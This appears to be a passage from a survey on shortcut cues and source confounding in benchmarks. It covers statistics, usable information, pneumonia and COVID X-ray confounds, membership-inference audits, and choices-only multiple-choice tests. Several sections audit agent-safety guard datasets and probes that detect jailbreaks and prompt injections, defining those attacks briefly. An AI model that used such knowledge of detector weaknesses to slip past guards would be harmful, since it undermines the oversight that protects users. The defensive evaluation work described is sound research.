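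The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, the threshold becomes 0.0025, and the chance of any false alarm falls to just under 5%. Namjoo and colleagues audited 14 benchmarks, so the corrected threshold would be about 0.0036. Eleven of the benchmarks have p-values of 0.0005 or less, well below that threshold. PIQA and BoolQ (0.018) meet only the uncorrected threshold, and RTE meets neither.

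The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary when cues overlap, as "opens with a negation" and "number of negation words" do. A permutation test can allow for the overlap. The auditor shuffles the labels many times, records the best score among all 20 cues after each shuffle, and then compares the best real score with those recorded scores. The auditor can also search for cues in one half of the dataset and test the best one on the other half.

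Corrections work only if the auditor counts every cue that they tried, including those that they looked at informally and dropped.

### Metrics, units and sources in two agent-safety datasets

An audit can pass all these tests and still mislead if it uses the wrong metric, counts the wrong units or is interpreted too broadly. In *ToolSafe*, Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for guards that check an AI agent's tool calls before they run, and trained a guard called TS-Guard. Two of the benchmark's datasets, AgentHarm-Traj and AgentDojo-Traj, contain records of agents' work split into steps, with each step labeled safe or unsafe. Demirkiran and Ernstberger audited both datasets in *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*.

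AgentHarm-Traj has 525 unsafe steps and 206 safe ones. A rule that labels every step unsafe has a precision of 525/731 and perfect recall, which gives it an F1 of 0.836. Its balanced accuracy is 0.500, because it cannot tell safe steps from unsafe ones. TS-Guard has an F1 of 0.902, only 0.066 higher than this rule's, and a balanced accuracy of 0.754.

The 731 steps come from only 197 interactions, and all the steps in an interaction have the same label. The 72 harmful interactions average 7.29 steps each, and the 125 benign ones average 1.65. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger gave every interaction equal weight, TS-Guard's F1 fell from 0.902 to 0.719, while its balanced accuracy rose slightly, to 0.776.

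The published scores imply that TS-Guard catches about 97% of unsafe cases under either weighting. It also wrongly flags 46% of safe steps, or 42% with equal weighting. Its F1 falls under equal weighting because safe cases make up 28% of the steps but 63% of the interactions, so false alarms count for more. The F1 of a rule that calls everything unsafe would fall further, from 0.836 to 0.535, so TS-Guard's lead over that rule grows.

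A claim about how often a guard judges tool calls correctly needs scores by step, while one about how many tasks it handles correctly needs scores by interaction. But some of the extra harmful steps may be duplicates, because 57 of the 72 harmful interactions contain repeated step identifiers and none of the benign ones do.

AgentDojo-Traj has 352 unsafe and 868 safe steps from four domains, including banking. The audit classifier was a lookup table that predicted the most common training label for each tool name, or the most common label overall if the name was new. Its F1 was 0.901 when the training and test sets shared domains but no interactions. It fell to 0.495 under source holdout, where each domain in turn was left out of training.

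The main reason is that the domains have few tools in common:

| Steps in the held-out domains | Number | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool name seen in training | 211 | 0.797 | 0.508 |
| Tool name not seen in training | 1,009 | 0.000 | 0.500 |
| All | 1,220 | 0.495 | 0.658 |

The table had no entry for 83% of the steps and called all of them safe. On the 211 steps with familiar names, its F1 was 0.797, but calling every one of them unsafe would have scored 0.808, so the result doesn't show that the table's entries work in new domains. The overall balanced accuracy of 0.658 is also misleading, because the table is at or near chance within each group. The overall score is higher because steps with familiar names are unsafe far more often (68%, compared with 21% for the others) and the table called nearly all of them unsafe.

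Tool names predict the labels of new interactions in familiar domains (F1 0.901), so the dataset contains a strong cue. A table learned in some domains is of little use in another (F1 0.495). A guard trained on steps from the same four domains could therefore benefit from the cue, but one that had never encountered those domains could not have learned this table elsewhere.

Demirkiran and Ernstberger also tried a fixed rule on AgentDojo-Traj. The rule labels a step unsafe if the preceding record contains the tags that AgentDojo's attacks put around malicious text and the tool's name starts with one of 11 verbs, such as "send" or "delete". Its F1 was 0.802, compared with 0.448 for labeling every step unsafe. They settled on the rule after inspecting the data and call it exploratory, so a test on fresh data would be stronger evidence.

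### Measuring a cue in bits

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) introduced usable information, which measures how much an input helps a particular kind of classifier predict the label. It subtracts the score for ignoring the input, so it is easier to compare across datasets than accuracy or F1.

Their motivating example is an encrypted message. In Shannon's classical information theory, the message contains as much information about an enemy's plans as the plain text does, because unlimited computation could decode it. To a reader who cannot break the code, it is useless. Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a family *V* of permitted classifiers. Each classifier *f* in the family assigns probabilities to the labels, either from the input *X* or from a blank input, ∅:

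Hᵥ(Y) = inf E[−log₂ f[∅](Y)]

Hᵥ(Y | X) = inf E[−log₂ f[X](Y)]

Iᵥ(X → Y) = Hᵥ(Y) − Hᵥ(Y | X)

Here E is the average over examples, and "inf" is the lowest value that any classifier in *V* can approach. The negative log of a probability, −log₂, measures surprise in bits. It is 0 if the classifier gave the true label a probability of 100%, 1 if it gave 50%, and higher if it gave less than 50%. Hᵥ(Y) is the average surprise without the input, Hᵥ(Y | X) is the average surprise with it, and the difference is the usable information.

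In a shortcut audit, *X* is the suspected cue and *V* is the kind of classifier used. The same cue can provide many bits of usable information to a large neural network and none to a logistic regression, so a result applies only to the combination of cue and classifier tested. If *V* contains every possible function, usable information equals Shannon mutual information.

Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, added a version for single examples, pointwise V-information (PVI). An auditor trains one model, *g*′, with the inputs and another, *g*, with blank inputs. For a held-out example *x* with true label *y*:

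PVI(x → y) = −log₂ g[∅](y) + log₂ g′[x](y)

On a balanced two-way benchmark, *g* gives each label a probability of 0.5, so the first term is 1 bit. If the audit classifier gives the true label a probability of 0.8, the cue supplies 1 + log₂(0.8), or about 0.68 bits. If it gives the true label a probability of only 0.2, the cue supplies 1 + log₂(0.2), or about −1.32 bits, because it led the classifier to favor the wrong label.

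The average over all examples estimates the usable information. A classifier that always assigns probability 0.8 to its predicted label, and is right 80% of the time, gets 0.8 × 0.68 − 0.2 × 1.32 = 0.28 bits per example. If it assigned 0.99 to the same predictions, its accuracy would still be 80%, but the average would fall to −0.34 bits. True usable information cannot be negative, because a permitted classifier can always ignore the input. A clearly negative estimate therefore suggests that the classifier is badly trained or overconfident, and does not show that the cue is useless.

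Ethayarajh and colleagues saw a milder form of this when they trained four language models on SNLI for ten passes through the data. By the end, the estimated information had fallen to its lowest point for every model, while test accuracy had dropped only slightly. An auditor who measures information in bits should stop training before the estimate falls this way.

They also measured what different parts of SNLI's inputs supplied to BERT, a language model from 2018. These are the average bits per example for each label:

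| Input | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise and hypothesis | 1.188 | 1.064 | 1.309 |
| The same words, shuffled | 1.130 | 0.984 | 1.224 |
| Hypothesis only | 0.573 | 0.553 | 0.585 |
| Words shared by both sentences | 0.415 | 0.177 | 0.298 |
| Premise only | 0.032 | −0.016 | −0.016 |

The hypothesis alone provides nearly half as much information about the label as the full input. The premise alone provides almost none, as expected when crowd workers wrote a hypothesis for each label for every premise. Scores for different inputs should not be added, because the inputs can contain some of the same information.

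Even when a cue's strength is measured in bits, whether it counts can depend on the chosen threshold. *Data Checklist* (Zhang, Behzad and colleagues, 2024) turns usable information into pass-or-fail tests for datasets, with a default tolerance of 0.01 bits. In a dataset of hateful and offensive tweets, a list of offensive words supplied 0.563 of the 0.649 bits available to the model. The rest of the text counted as adding information beyond those words at a tolerance of 0.01 bits, but not at 0.1.

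Estimates in bits also have sampling error. Xu and colleagues proved an upper limit on this error that typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples and grows with the complexity of the classifier family. A tolerance of 0.01 bits is of little use if the dataset is too small to measure such a difference.

### Comparing an audit score with a model's score

Namjoo and colleagues report that their six-feature classifier scored 68.9% on TruthfulQA, higher than the best score on one public leaderboard in May 2026 (66.9%). They add that the two scores measure different things, because the models on the leaderboard see the questions. They also report that current models come close to human performance on the two-answer version of the benchmark, so the leaderboard is a poor guide to what models can do.

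Subtracting an audit classifier's score from a language model's score does not separate shortcut use from ability, even if both scores use the same items and metric. Suppose the classifier gets 69 of 100 items right and the model gets 90. They must both get at least 59 of the same items right, but the model may have answered all of those from knowledge, so its ability may account for more than the 21-point difference. A model that scored 60 could still rely on shortcuts, because it might follow the same cue less consistently than a classifier trained to exploit it.

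An audit score is useful as a second baseline alongside chance. If the items, metric and unit of analysis match, an audit score of 69% means a system could get 69% without the intended ability, so a model's score of 70% is weak evidence of that ability. A model that scores 95% did better than the audit classifier did with these cues, although a better classifier or other cues might close the gap. To find out whether the model itself uses a cue, a researcher has to change the cue and see whether the model's answers change, as Demirkiran and Ernstberger did with paired edits.

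## What happens when the two classes come from different sources?

Collecting a dataset's positive and negative examples separately is often easiest. A researcher who wants to detect COVID-19 might download X-rays of infected patients from one archive and X-rays of everyone else from another. Anything that identifies the archive, such as the scanner's contrast setting or a letter printed in the corner, then predicts the label. This problem is called source confounding. MSSBench has it because its safe and unsafe pictures came from different places. A probe for whether a language model can recognise a test has the same problem if its two kinds of prompt come from different collections.

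The sources don't have to separate the classes completely. Suppose a dataset combines sources A and B, and a rule gives every example from A a higher score than every example from B. If *a* is the share of the positives that come from A, and *b* is the share of the negatives that do, the rule's AUC is

AUC = (1 + *a* − *b*) / 2

The rule ranks a pair correctly when the positive comes from A and the negative from B, and a pair from the same source counts as half correct. The AUC is therefore 1 if all the positives come from A and all the negatives from B, and 0.5 if the same fraction of each class comes from A, however different the two sources look.

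### Pneumonia and the hospital

The pneumonia system that had learned to recognise hospitals comes from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), which used 158,323 chest X-rays from three hospital systems: Mount Sinai in New York, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Mount Sinai's patients were probably sicker, since most of its images came from portable scanners, which hospitals use for inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department. Its labelling was also looser, since a case counted as positive even if the radiologist's report raised pneumonia only as a possibility.

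Of the Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays with pneumonia, 91% came from Mount Sinai, compared with 20% of those without it. By the formula above, predicting pneumonia from the hospital alone should give an AUC of about 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 on the test images with a rule that used only each hospital's pneumonia rate.

They then trained convolutional networks on images from one hospital or both. These are the AUCs on new images:

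| Training images | Mount Sinai | NIH | Mount Sinai and NIH mixed | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on the mixed test set. Within either hospital, where knowing the hospital doesn't help, it did about as well as a network trained on that hospital alone. A developer who tested it only on the mixed set would have greatly overestimated how well it could tell sick patients from healthy ones at the same hospital.

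Most of the drop from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana comes from the inflated score on the mixture rather than a failure to work in a new place, since 0.815 is no worse than the network's scores within the two hospitals it trained on. The Indiana figure is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.745 to 0.885, because only 39 of the images there had a pneumonia label.

Another network, trained to identify the hospital, was correct for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai's. It used the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the X-ray, but covering the token would not have hidden the source. Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions and found that, on average, 36 of them were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence.

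Using data from a single hospital doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. At Mount Sinai, a network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 portable scans came from the emergency department or the inpatient wards. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images had inverted colours. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so knowing the department helped predict the label.

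None of this proves that the pneumonia networks used the hospital as a clue. For that, Zech and colleagues ran an experiment in which they changed how strongly the hospital predicted the disease. They put together sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%:

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC on the two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
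|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The networks did better on data from the two hospitals they were trained on when the hospital was a stronger predictor of the label, regardless of which hospital had the sicker patients. Their performance in Indiana seems to have fallen at the same time, but there were so few cases that the confidence intervals overlap.

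### COVID-19 X-rays

Early in the pandemic, X-rays of COVID-19 patients were scarce, and developers often combined them with older images of other people. *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis* (2021) notes that most published studies took their non-COVID images from a collection of children aged one to five in Guangzhou, China. If the COVID-19 patients were adults, a classifier could do well by distinguishing children from adults.

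In 2021 Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee of the University of Washington published an audit of such classifiers. They were worried about "worst-case confounding", in which all the positive images come from one dataset and all the negative ones from another. According to their department, the Allen School (2021), they trained networks on a dataset that copied the published approach. The networks did well on held-out images from that dataset, but their accuracy fell by half on images from elsewhere. Networks trained on a second dataset showed a similar drop, even though its images came from a single region, which should have made it less prone to confounding.

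DeGrave and his colleagues also used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, to look for the cues themselves. Some maps highlighted the lungs, but others highlighted image corners or the letters that mark a patient's left or right side. Such maps are only suggestive, so they also edited the images. Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* describes how they swapped the written markers between a COVID-positive X-ray and a COVID-negative one, and found that the networks' performance depended on the markers. This paired edit is more direct evidence of shortcut reliance than the drop in performance on outside images.

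One recommendation is for every institution in a study to collect both positive and negative cases. Knowing the institution is then not enough to predict every label, but it can still be a strong cue, as it was with Mount Sinai and the NIH, which both had positive and negative cases. The institutions also need similar proportions of positive cases, or the developer has to balance them afterwards.

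*A Literature Review on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) covers 11 early studies of COVID-19 detection from chest X-rays. Only one tested its system on an independent dataset, so few of them could have noticed the problem. A later audit, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023), used classifiers that each detect one kind of cue. Image sharpness and contrast both predicted the label in COVIDx, an early open dataset assembled by computer scientists, but neither did in three datasets curated by medical professionals.

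Tests at outside hospitals have not replaced audits of this kind. *Externally Validated Deep Learning Analysis of Chest Radiographs* (2026) tested a COVID-19 classifier at an independent hospital but ran no targeted checks, such as masking the markers or everything outside the lungs. The paper reports that it therefore can't rule out remaining confounding.

### Name that dataset

Choosing sources that look alike may not prevent source confounding, because a classifier may still be able to tell them apart. For their "Name That Dataset" test in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) trained a simple classifier on 1,000 images from each of 12 datasets to identify which dataset a new image came from. The classifier was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing, and its accuracy was still rising as they added training images.

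Some of the datasets had different aims, such as showing whole street scenes or single objects, which made the game easier. Torralba and Efros therefore repeated it with only cropped pictures of cars from five datasets. The classifier got 61% right, compared with 20% for guessing. Caltech-101 had mostly side views, and ImageNet had many racing cars.

Over the next decade, researchers built far larger and more varied datasets, partly in response to such findings, but this did not make it harder to identify which dataset an image came from. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (Liu and He, 2024) tested this on YFCC (photographs from Flickr), CC (captioned pictures from around the internet) and DataComp (pictures from a general web crawl). After training on a million images from each, a modern network correctly identified the source of 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% for guessing. A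 network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%.

Across all 20 ways of choosing three datasets from a list of six, accuracy ranged from 62.8% to 92.7%. It was lowest for CC, DataComp and LAION. DataComp and LAION both draw on the same web crawl, Common Crawl, so a shared origin seems to make datasets harder to tell apart, but 62.8% is still nearly twice the one-in-three chance rate.

As a control, Liu and He drew several random samples from a single dataset and trained a network to tell the samples apart. The network could do this only by memorising which image was in which sample, and it failed when they added more images or altered them at random during training. Its success at telling real datasets apart therefore came from general differences between them. The features it learned from the real datasets were also useful for recognising objects, so some of these differences were in what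 the images showed.

### Guessing what a model trained on

Membership inference means working out whether a particular text or image was in a model's training data. People use it to look for copyrighted books or leaked test questions, for example. A method for doing this is called an attack. A simple attack measures how well the model predicts a text and classifies the text as a "member" if the prediction is unusually good.

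To test an attack, researchers need examples that they know were in the training data (members) and examples that they know were not (non-members). The cleanest method is to split a collection at random and train the model on one part. This is rarely possible for large models, because outsiders can't retrain them and the developers usually haven't set aside a random sample. Researchers have instead collected non-members afterwards, often from material published after the model's training cutoff. The two classes then come from different periods or collection procedures.

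Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, audited eight datasets of this kind. Their audit classifiers were "blind", meaning that they never consulted the model whose training data was in question. On every dataset, a blind classifier beat the best published attack:

| Dataset | Non-members | Measure | Best attack | Blind classifier |
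|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Wikipedia pages from 2023 or later (members: before 2017) | Members found at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | Books first published in 2023 or later | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal Wiki | Wikipedia articles from after August 2023 | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Temporal arXiv | Scientific papers from just after the training data ended | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
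| arXiv, all months against one | Papers from March 2023 | Members found at 1% false positives | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv, one month against one | Papers from March 2023 (members: February 2023) | Members found at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| LAION-MI | Pictures with machine-translated captions | Members found at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Gutenberg | Old books added to the Project Gutenberg website after February 2019 | Members found at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |

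A false positive here is a non-member that the classifier labels as a member. At a 5% false-positive rate, random guessing would find 5% of the members.

On WikiMIA, the 94.7% comes from a bag-of-words classifier, which uses the words in a text and ignores their order. Das and colleagues trained it on 80% of the examples and tested it on the rest. They also tried a rule that needs no training, which avoids any unfair advantage over attacks that don't use labelled examples. The rule labels a text as a member if the latest date in it is before 2023. It found 52.3% of the members, which beats the best attack.

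Some of the datasets' makers had tried hard to match the two classes. For the Gutenberg dataset, they used only books first published between 1850 and 1910. But Project Gutenberg begins each book with a preface containing links, whose endings changed at some point from ".htm" to ".html". Small differences like this let the blind classifier find 55.1% of the members. When Das and colleagues used only the text of the books, they still found 16.6%, compared with the 1% expected from guessing.

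LAION-MI went further by keeping only a subset in which a trained classifier had trouble distinguishing members' captions from non-members'. The match was good on average but not for unusual captions. A few of the members' captions contained Russian letters or a special kind of space, which the translation program hardly ever produced for the non-members. Such characters are rare, but they can still matter when a measure allows only 1% false positives, because the result then depends on a small number of confident guesses.

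Narrowing the time gap to a month didn't fully remove the cue either. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and papers from that month were about 25 times as likely to mention it as papers from February.

The blind classifier's lead is tiny on several datasets, and the results on Temporal Wiki and the one-month comparison are best treated as ties. Even a tie undermines the evaluation, because a classifier that never consults the model should do no better than guessing. Das and colleagues conclude that these evaluations can't be used to tell whether models leak their training data. The attacks may have detected some real leakage, but their scores are not evidence of it when a date rule or a word count does as well. Some evidence also suggests that the attacks benefited from the cues. In an experiment that Das and colleagues cite, attacks on the Pythia models worked better when the time gap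 between members and non-members was longer.

Das and colleagues proposed returning to random splits. The Pile, a large text collection, has an official test set, so researchers can run attacks on models trained on the rest. DataComp, which includes images, and its text counterpart, DataComp-LM, also offer models trained on random samples of a larger pool. Developers usually filter such a sample before training, so the researcher has to apply the same filter to the non-members, or the filter becomes a cue. Where no random split exists, Das and colleagues recommend comparing each attack with a strong blind classifier as well as with chance.

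### Malicious prompts from 18 datasets

Source confounding also affects tools that protect AI systems from malicious prompts. Malicious prompts include jailbreaks, which are written to make a model break its safety rules, and prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker hides in something an AI agent will read, such as an email.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) combines 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Merging two similar datasets left 17, of which six were entirely malicious and five entirely benign. One of the benign datasets consists of emails from the energy company Enron, so a classifier that learned to recognise Enron's emails would label all of them correctly without learning anything about attacks.

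The classifiers were probes on the activations of language models. On Llama-3.1-8B, a logistic regression had an AUC of 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation and 0.912 under source holdout, which leaves out one dataset at a time, meaning that the share of malicious–benign pairs it ranked wrongly rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. The AUCs for three other models also fell, from at least 0.998 to between 0.829 and 0.920.

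The datasets' official test sets would not have revealed the problem. The AUC on them was 0.997 because their prompts came from the same sources as the training data. From the official test set to source holdout, accuracy fell by 25.4 points on the jayavibhav dataset (94.5% to 69.1%) but by only 1.2 points on the safeguard dataset.

Fomin used a sparse autoencoder to find features that might be responsible. This is a second network that translates a model's activations into a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature represents one recognisable concept. A classifier trained on these features correctly identified a prompt's source dataset 96.6% of the time.

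Fomin then measured how much each feature's weight in the malicious-prompt classifier depended on any one dataset. If *w*ⱼ is the weight of feature *j* after training on everything, and *w*ⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight after training without dataset *i*, the feature's coefficient retention is

*r*ⱼ = minᵢ (*w*ⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / *w*ⱼ)

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 after training on all the datasets. If its weight stays between 1.8 and 2.1 whichever dataset is left out, its retention is 0.9. If its weight falls to 0.1 when one particular dataset is left out, its retention is 0.05, and nearly all its apparent value came from that dataset. A negative retention means the feature switches from indicating one class to indicating the other when a dataset is left out.

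Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. By this standard, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights were shortcuts. Eight of them were not much more common in malicious prompts than in benign ones. The other six were much more common in malicious prompts, so a simple comparison of the two classes would have mistaken them for good evidence of an attack. One of the six kept only 3% of its weight without the jayavibhav dataset. The number of shortcuts depends heavily on the cutoff: 7 of the 50 features would count at 0.3, and 28 would count at 0.7.

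Seven standard remedies, including reweighting the datasets and training the classifier to ignore the source, did little to improve performance under source holdout, with the best adding 0.7 percentage points. The worst remedy, removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset, lowered performance by 1.75 points overall. It raised accuracy by 21.4 points on one set of email attacks but lowered it by 34.4 points on InjecAgent, a set of attacks hidden in the output of software tools. Removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. The information that identifies a dataset therefore seems to overlap with the information that identifies an attack, which makes it hard to remove one and keep the other.

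### What else a source holdout removes

Some of the drop from 0.996 to 0.912 may have causes other than shortcuts. Leaving out a dataset also removes legitimate variety from the training data, such as a kind of attack that the other datasets don't contain, so even a classifier with no shortcuts could do worse.

Fomin doesn't claim that shortcuts cause the gap. Removing the 14 shortcut features changed the AUC by only 0.1 points. Fomin attributes this to other features making up for the missing ones, as happened with the overlapping negation features in TruthfulQA. But we would also expect this result if the removed features had never mattered much.

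Another of Fomin's experiments left out whole categories of attack from training. Two of the datasets, AdvBench and HarmBench, consist of plain requests for harmful material. The probe caught 71.1% of these requests when Fomin left out one dataset at a time, but only 44.6% when both were left out. The drop could come from a style that the two datasets share, but it could equally come from testing the probe on plain harmful requests after training it on none.

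About half of the prompts in the jayavibhav dataset are malicious, so recognising that a prompt comes from it barely helps to predict the label. Yet its drop was the largest of the six that Fomin reports, so the cause must be something within the dataset. It might be a shortcut, an unusual type of attack or a different definition of malicious.

Coefficient retention has the same ambiguity. A feature that detects instructions hidden in emails would lose much of its weight if the main source of such attacks were missing, even though the classifier should be using it. The overall AUC under source holdout has another problem because it pools scores from 17 classifiers. If one classifier generally gives higher scores than another, the AUC falls even when each ranks its own prompts well.

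Sources can also differ in difficulty. Torralba and Efros trained systems to find images containing people and measured average precision, which is high when a system ranks the correct images first. A system trained on ImageNet scored 20.7% on ImageNet and an average of 33.9% on five other datasets, mainly because two of the others were very easy. A source holdout would have made this system look better than it was. In medicine, patients also change. *Assessment of a deep learning model for COVID-19 classification on chest radiographs* (2023) reports that a network's AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67 on a newer set of X-rays, and lists differences in vaccination, age, sex and severity of disease among the possible reasons.

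A source holdout can also understate the problem. If the held-out dataset was built in the same way as one that remains, the classifier's shortcut can still work on it. Fomin found that 10.5% of the prompts, all of them benign, had exact copies in another dataset, so some of the "unseen" prompts were in the training data.

Zech and colleagues' experiment with artificial pneumonia rates avoids much of this ambiguity because it kept the hospitals the same and changed only the link between hospital and disease. A similar experiment on malicious prompts would need sources that contain both classes. Only six of Fomin's 17 datasets contain both, and in two of those more than 90% of the prompts are malicious.

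## Can multiple-choice questions be answered without the question?

In a multiple-choice question, the correct option is a positive example and the wrong options are negative examples. They often come from different sources, since a question writer can look up the correct answer but has to invent the wrong ones. If this makes the correct option look different, a solver may be able to pick it out without reading the question.

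The choices-only test checks whether a model can answer without seeing the question. The auditor shows the model only the options and compares its accuracy with guessing. As in the blind tests of picture benchmarks, the auditor can either prompt an existing model, sometimes with a few solved examples, or first fine-tune one on the options and correct answers of other questions.

MMLU-Pro has exam-style questions with up to ten options, so guessing gets about 10%. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3-4B, a small language model, the answer options without the questions. It scored 23% when prompted and 41% after fine-tuning.

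### Early results with language models

Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four open models only the answer options from three benchmarks: ARC (school science), MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) and HellaSwag (common sense). In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model clearly beat a rule that always gives the most common answer. Llama 2 70B had the highest score, 58.5% on HellaSwag. In HellaSwag, unlike the other two, people wrote the correct answers and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so a difference in style may have revealed which answers were correct.

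They tested three explanations:

- Memorisation. They showed the models the question with blank options, or with the correct answer in all four positions. Only a model that had memorised the correct letter could do well, and the models hardly ever beat the baseline.
- Cues in single options. They asked the models to judge each option by itself. On ARC and MMLU this worked less well than showing all the options together, so the models gained something from comparing them.
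- Guessing the question. They asked the models to write the missing question and then answer it. They examined 43 ARC cases in which Llama 2 chose correctly after writing a question that one of the options could answer. In 42% of these, its question meant the same as the original.

Another early audit used much simpler classifiers. Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, studied 19 benchmarks in which every question has the same possible answers, such as "true" and "false". There are no informative options to isolate in these, so they looked for cues in the full prompt. They trained logistic regressions on its single words and two-word sequences, and on measures of its readability. Their measure was Cohen's kappa, which rescales accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and perfection scores 1:

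κ = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

On a balanced two-way benchmark, 60% accuracy gives a κ of 0.2. The classifiers exceeded 0.2 on nine of the 19 benchmarks and 0.6 on a few, including SpaceNLI, a test of spatial reasoning.

Pacchiardi and colleagues then checked whether language models did better on the questions that the classifiers got right. They found moderate evidence of this for models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral AI and Writer. They call the result inconclusive because those questions might just be easier. The split of SNLI into "easy" and "hard" examples has the same weakness.

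### The odd one out in TruthfulQA

The original multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA paired each true answer with several false ones, many of which said nearly the same thing. Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja showed how to exploit this in *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025). One question asks what the song "Puff the Magic Dragon" is really about, and the options are smoking weed, smoking marijuana, drug use and the loss of innocence in children. Smoking weed and smoking marijuana mean the same thing, and only one option can be correct, so both must be wrong. Of the remaining two, the loss of innocence is the better guess because the other three options are all about drugs.

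Turner went through 256 questions by hand and calculated that these two tricks, eliminating options that imply another option and picking the odd one out, could reach 79.6% accuracy, compared with 22.4% for guessing. The 79.6% is probably slightly too high because of a labelling mistake. When he had a language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, apply the tricks without seeing the questions, it scored 66.6%.

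The benchmark's creators responded with a two-option version in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025). They explain that the answer lists contained paraphrases because the benchmark was originally meant to grade free answers against a varied list of references. Their original scoring method also gave models no chance to compare options, because it calculated the probability the model assigned to each answer separately and took the highest. The weakness became exploitable when other researchers began showing models all the options at once.

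For the new version, Evans and colleagues selected one false answer per question by hand, matching the true one in format and length where they could. They also argue that models had not exploited the old version much, since nearly all of them scored higher on the new one. This is weak evidence, because guessing is easier with fewer options. A model that can answer 60% of the questions and guesses the rest would score 80% with two options and about 69% on the old version. Even if the odd-one-out trick added ten points to its old score, it would still score higher on the new version.

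The two-option version has shortcuts of its own, as the six-feature audit showed.

### Training a classifier on the options

Chandak and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on the options from several benchmarks. They used a benchmark's own training set if it had one, and otherwise trained on half of the test set and tested on the other half. The last column below uses the formula for κ, with random guessing as chance, to make benchmarks with different numbers of options comparable:

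| Benchmark | Guessing | Options only | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% | 0.91 |
| TruthfulQA, two options | 50% | 83% | 0.66 |
| MMMU-Pro | 10% | 51% | 0.46 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 0.34 |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 0.27 |
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 0.19 |

GoldenSwag is a cleaned-up subset of HellaSwag. Without the question, prompted models find the right answer less often on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, but fine-tuned models reach 93% accuracy on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag. The cleaning therefore removed the cues that prompted models used but left others.

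The questions in MMMU-Pro are about pictures, but the classifier was given neither the pictures nor the questions. MMMU-Pro's makers had removed questions that a text-only model could answer and increased the number of options to ten. In the audit by Brown and colleagues, a model gained almost nothing from fine-tuning on the original MMMU. The new options may therefore have introduced the patterns, but the two audits differ in too many ways to be sure.

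Some cues are easy to see. One MMLU-Pro question asks for a change in entropy, and the correct option, "0", is the only one of the ten without a unit. In another, about the parts of a cell, the correct option is a much longer list than the others.

Chandak and colleagues suspect that wrong options written by language models make it easier to pick the right answer without seeing the question. MMLU-Pro took questions from MMLU and used GPT-4 Turbo to write more wrong options. The extra options made a random guess much less likely to be right, but the classifier's accuracy rose from 39% on MMLU to 41% on MMLU-Pro. It reached 61% on an imitation of MMLU whose questions and options were all written by a language model. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the options, because the benchmarks also contain different questions.

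In a small experiment in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) kept 113 law exam questions the same but had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write new wrong options. When shown only the options, Sonnet chose the correct answer 38.1% of the time with the new wrong options and 27.4% with the human-written ones. The confidence intervals overlap, so this is only a hint that a model may recognise its own writing.

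### Guessing the hidden question

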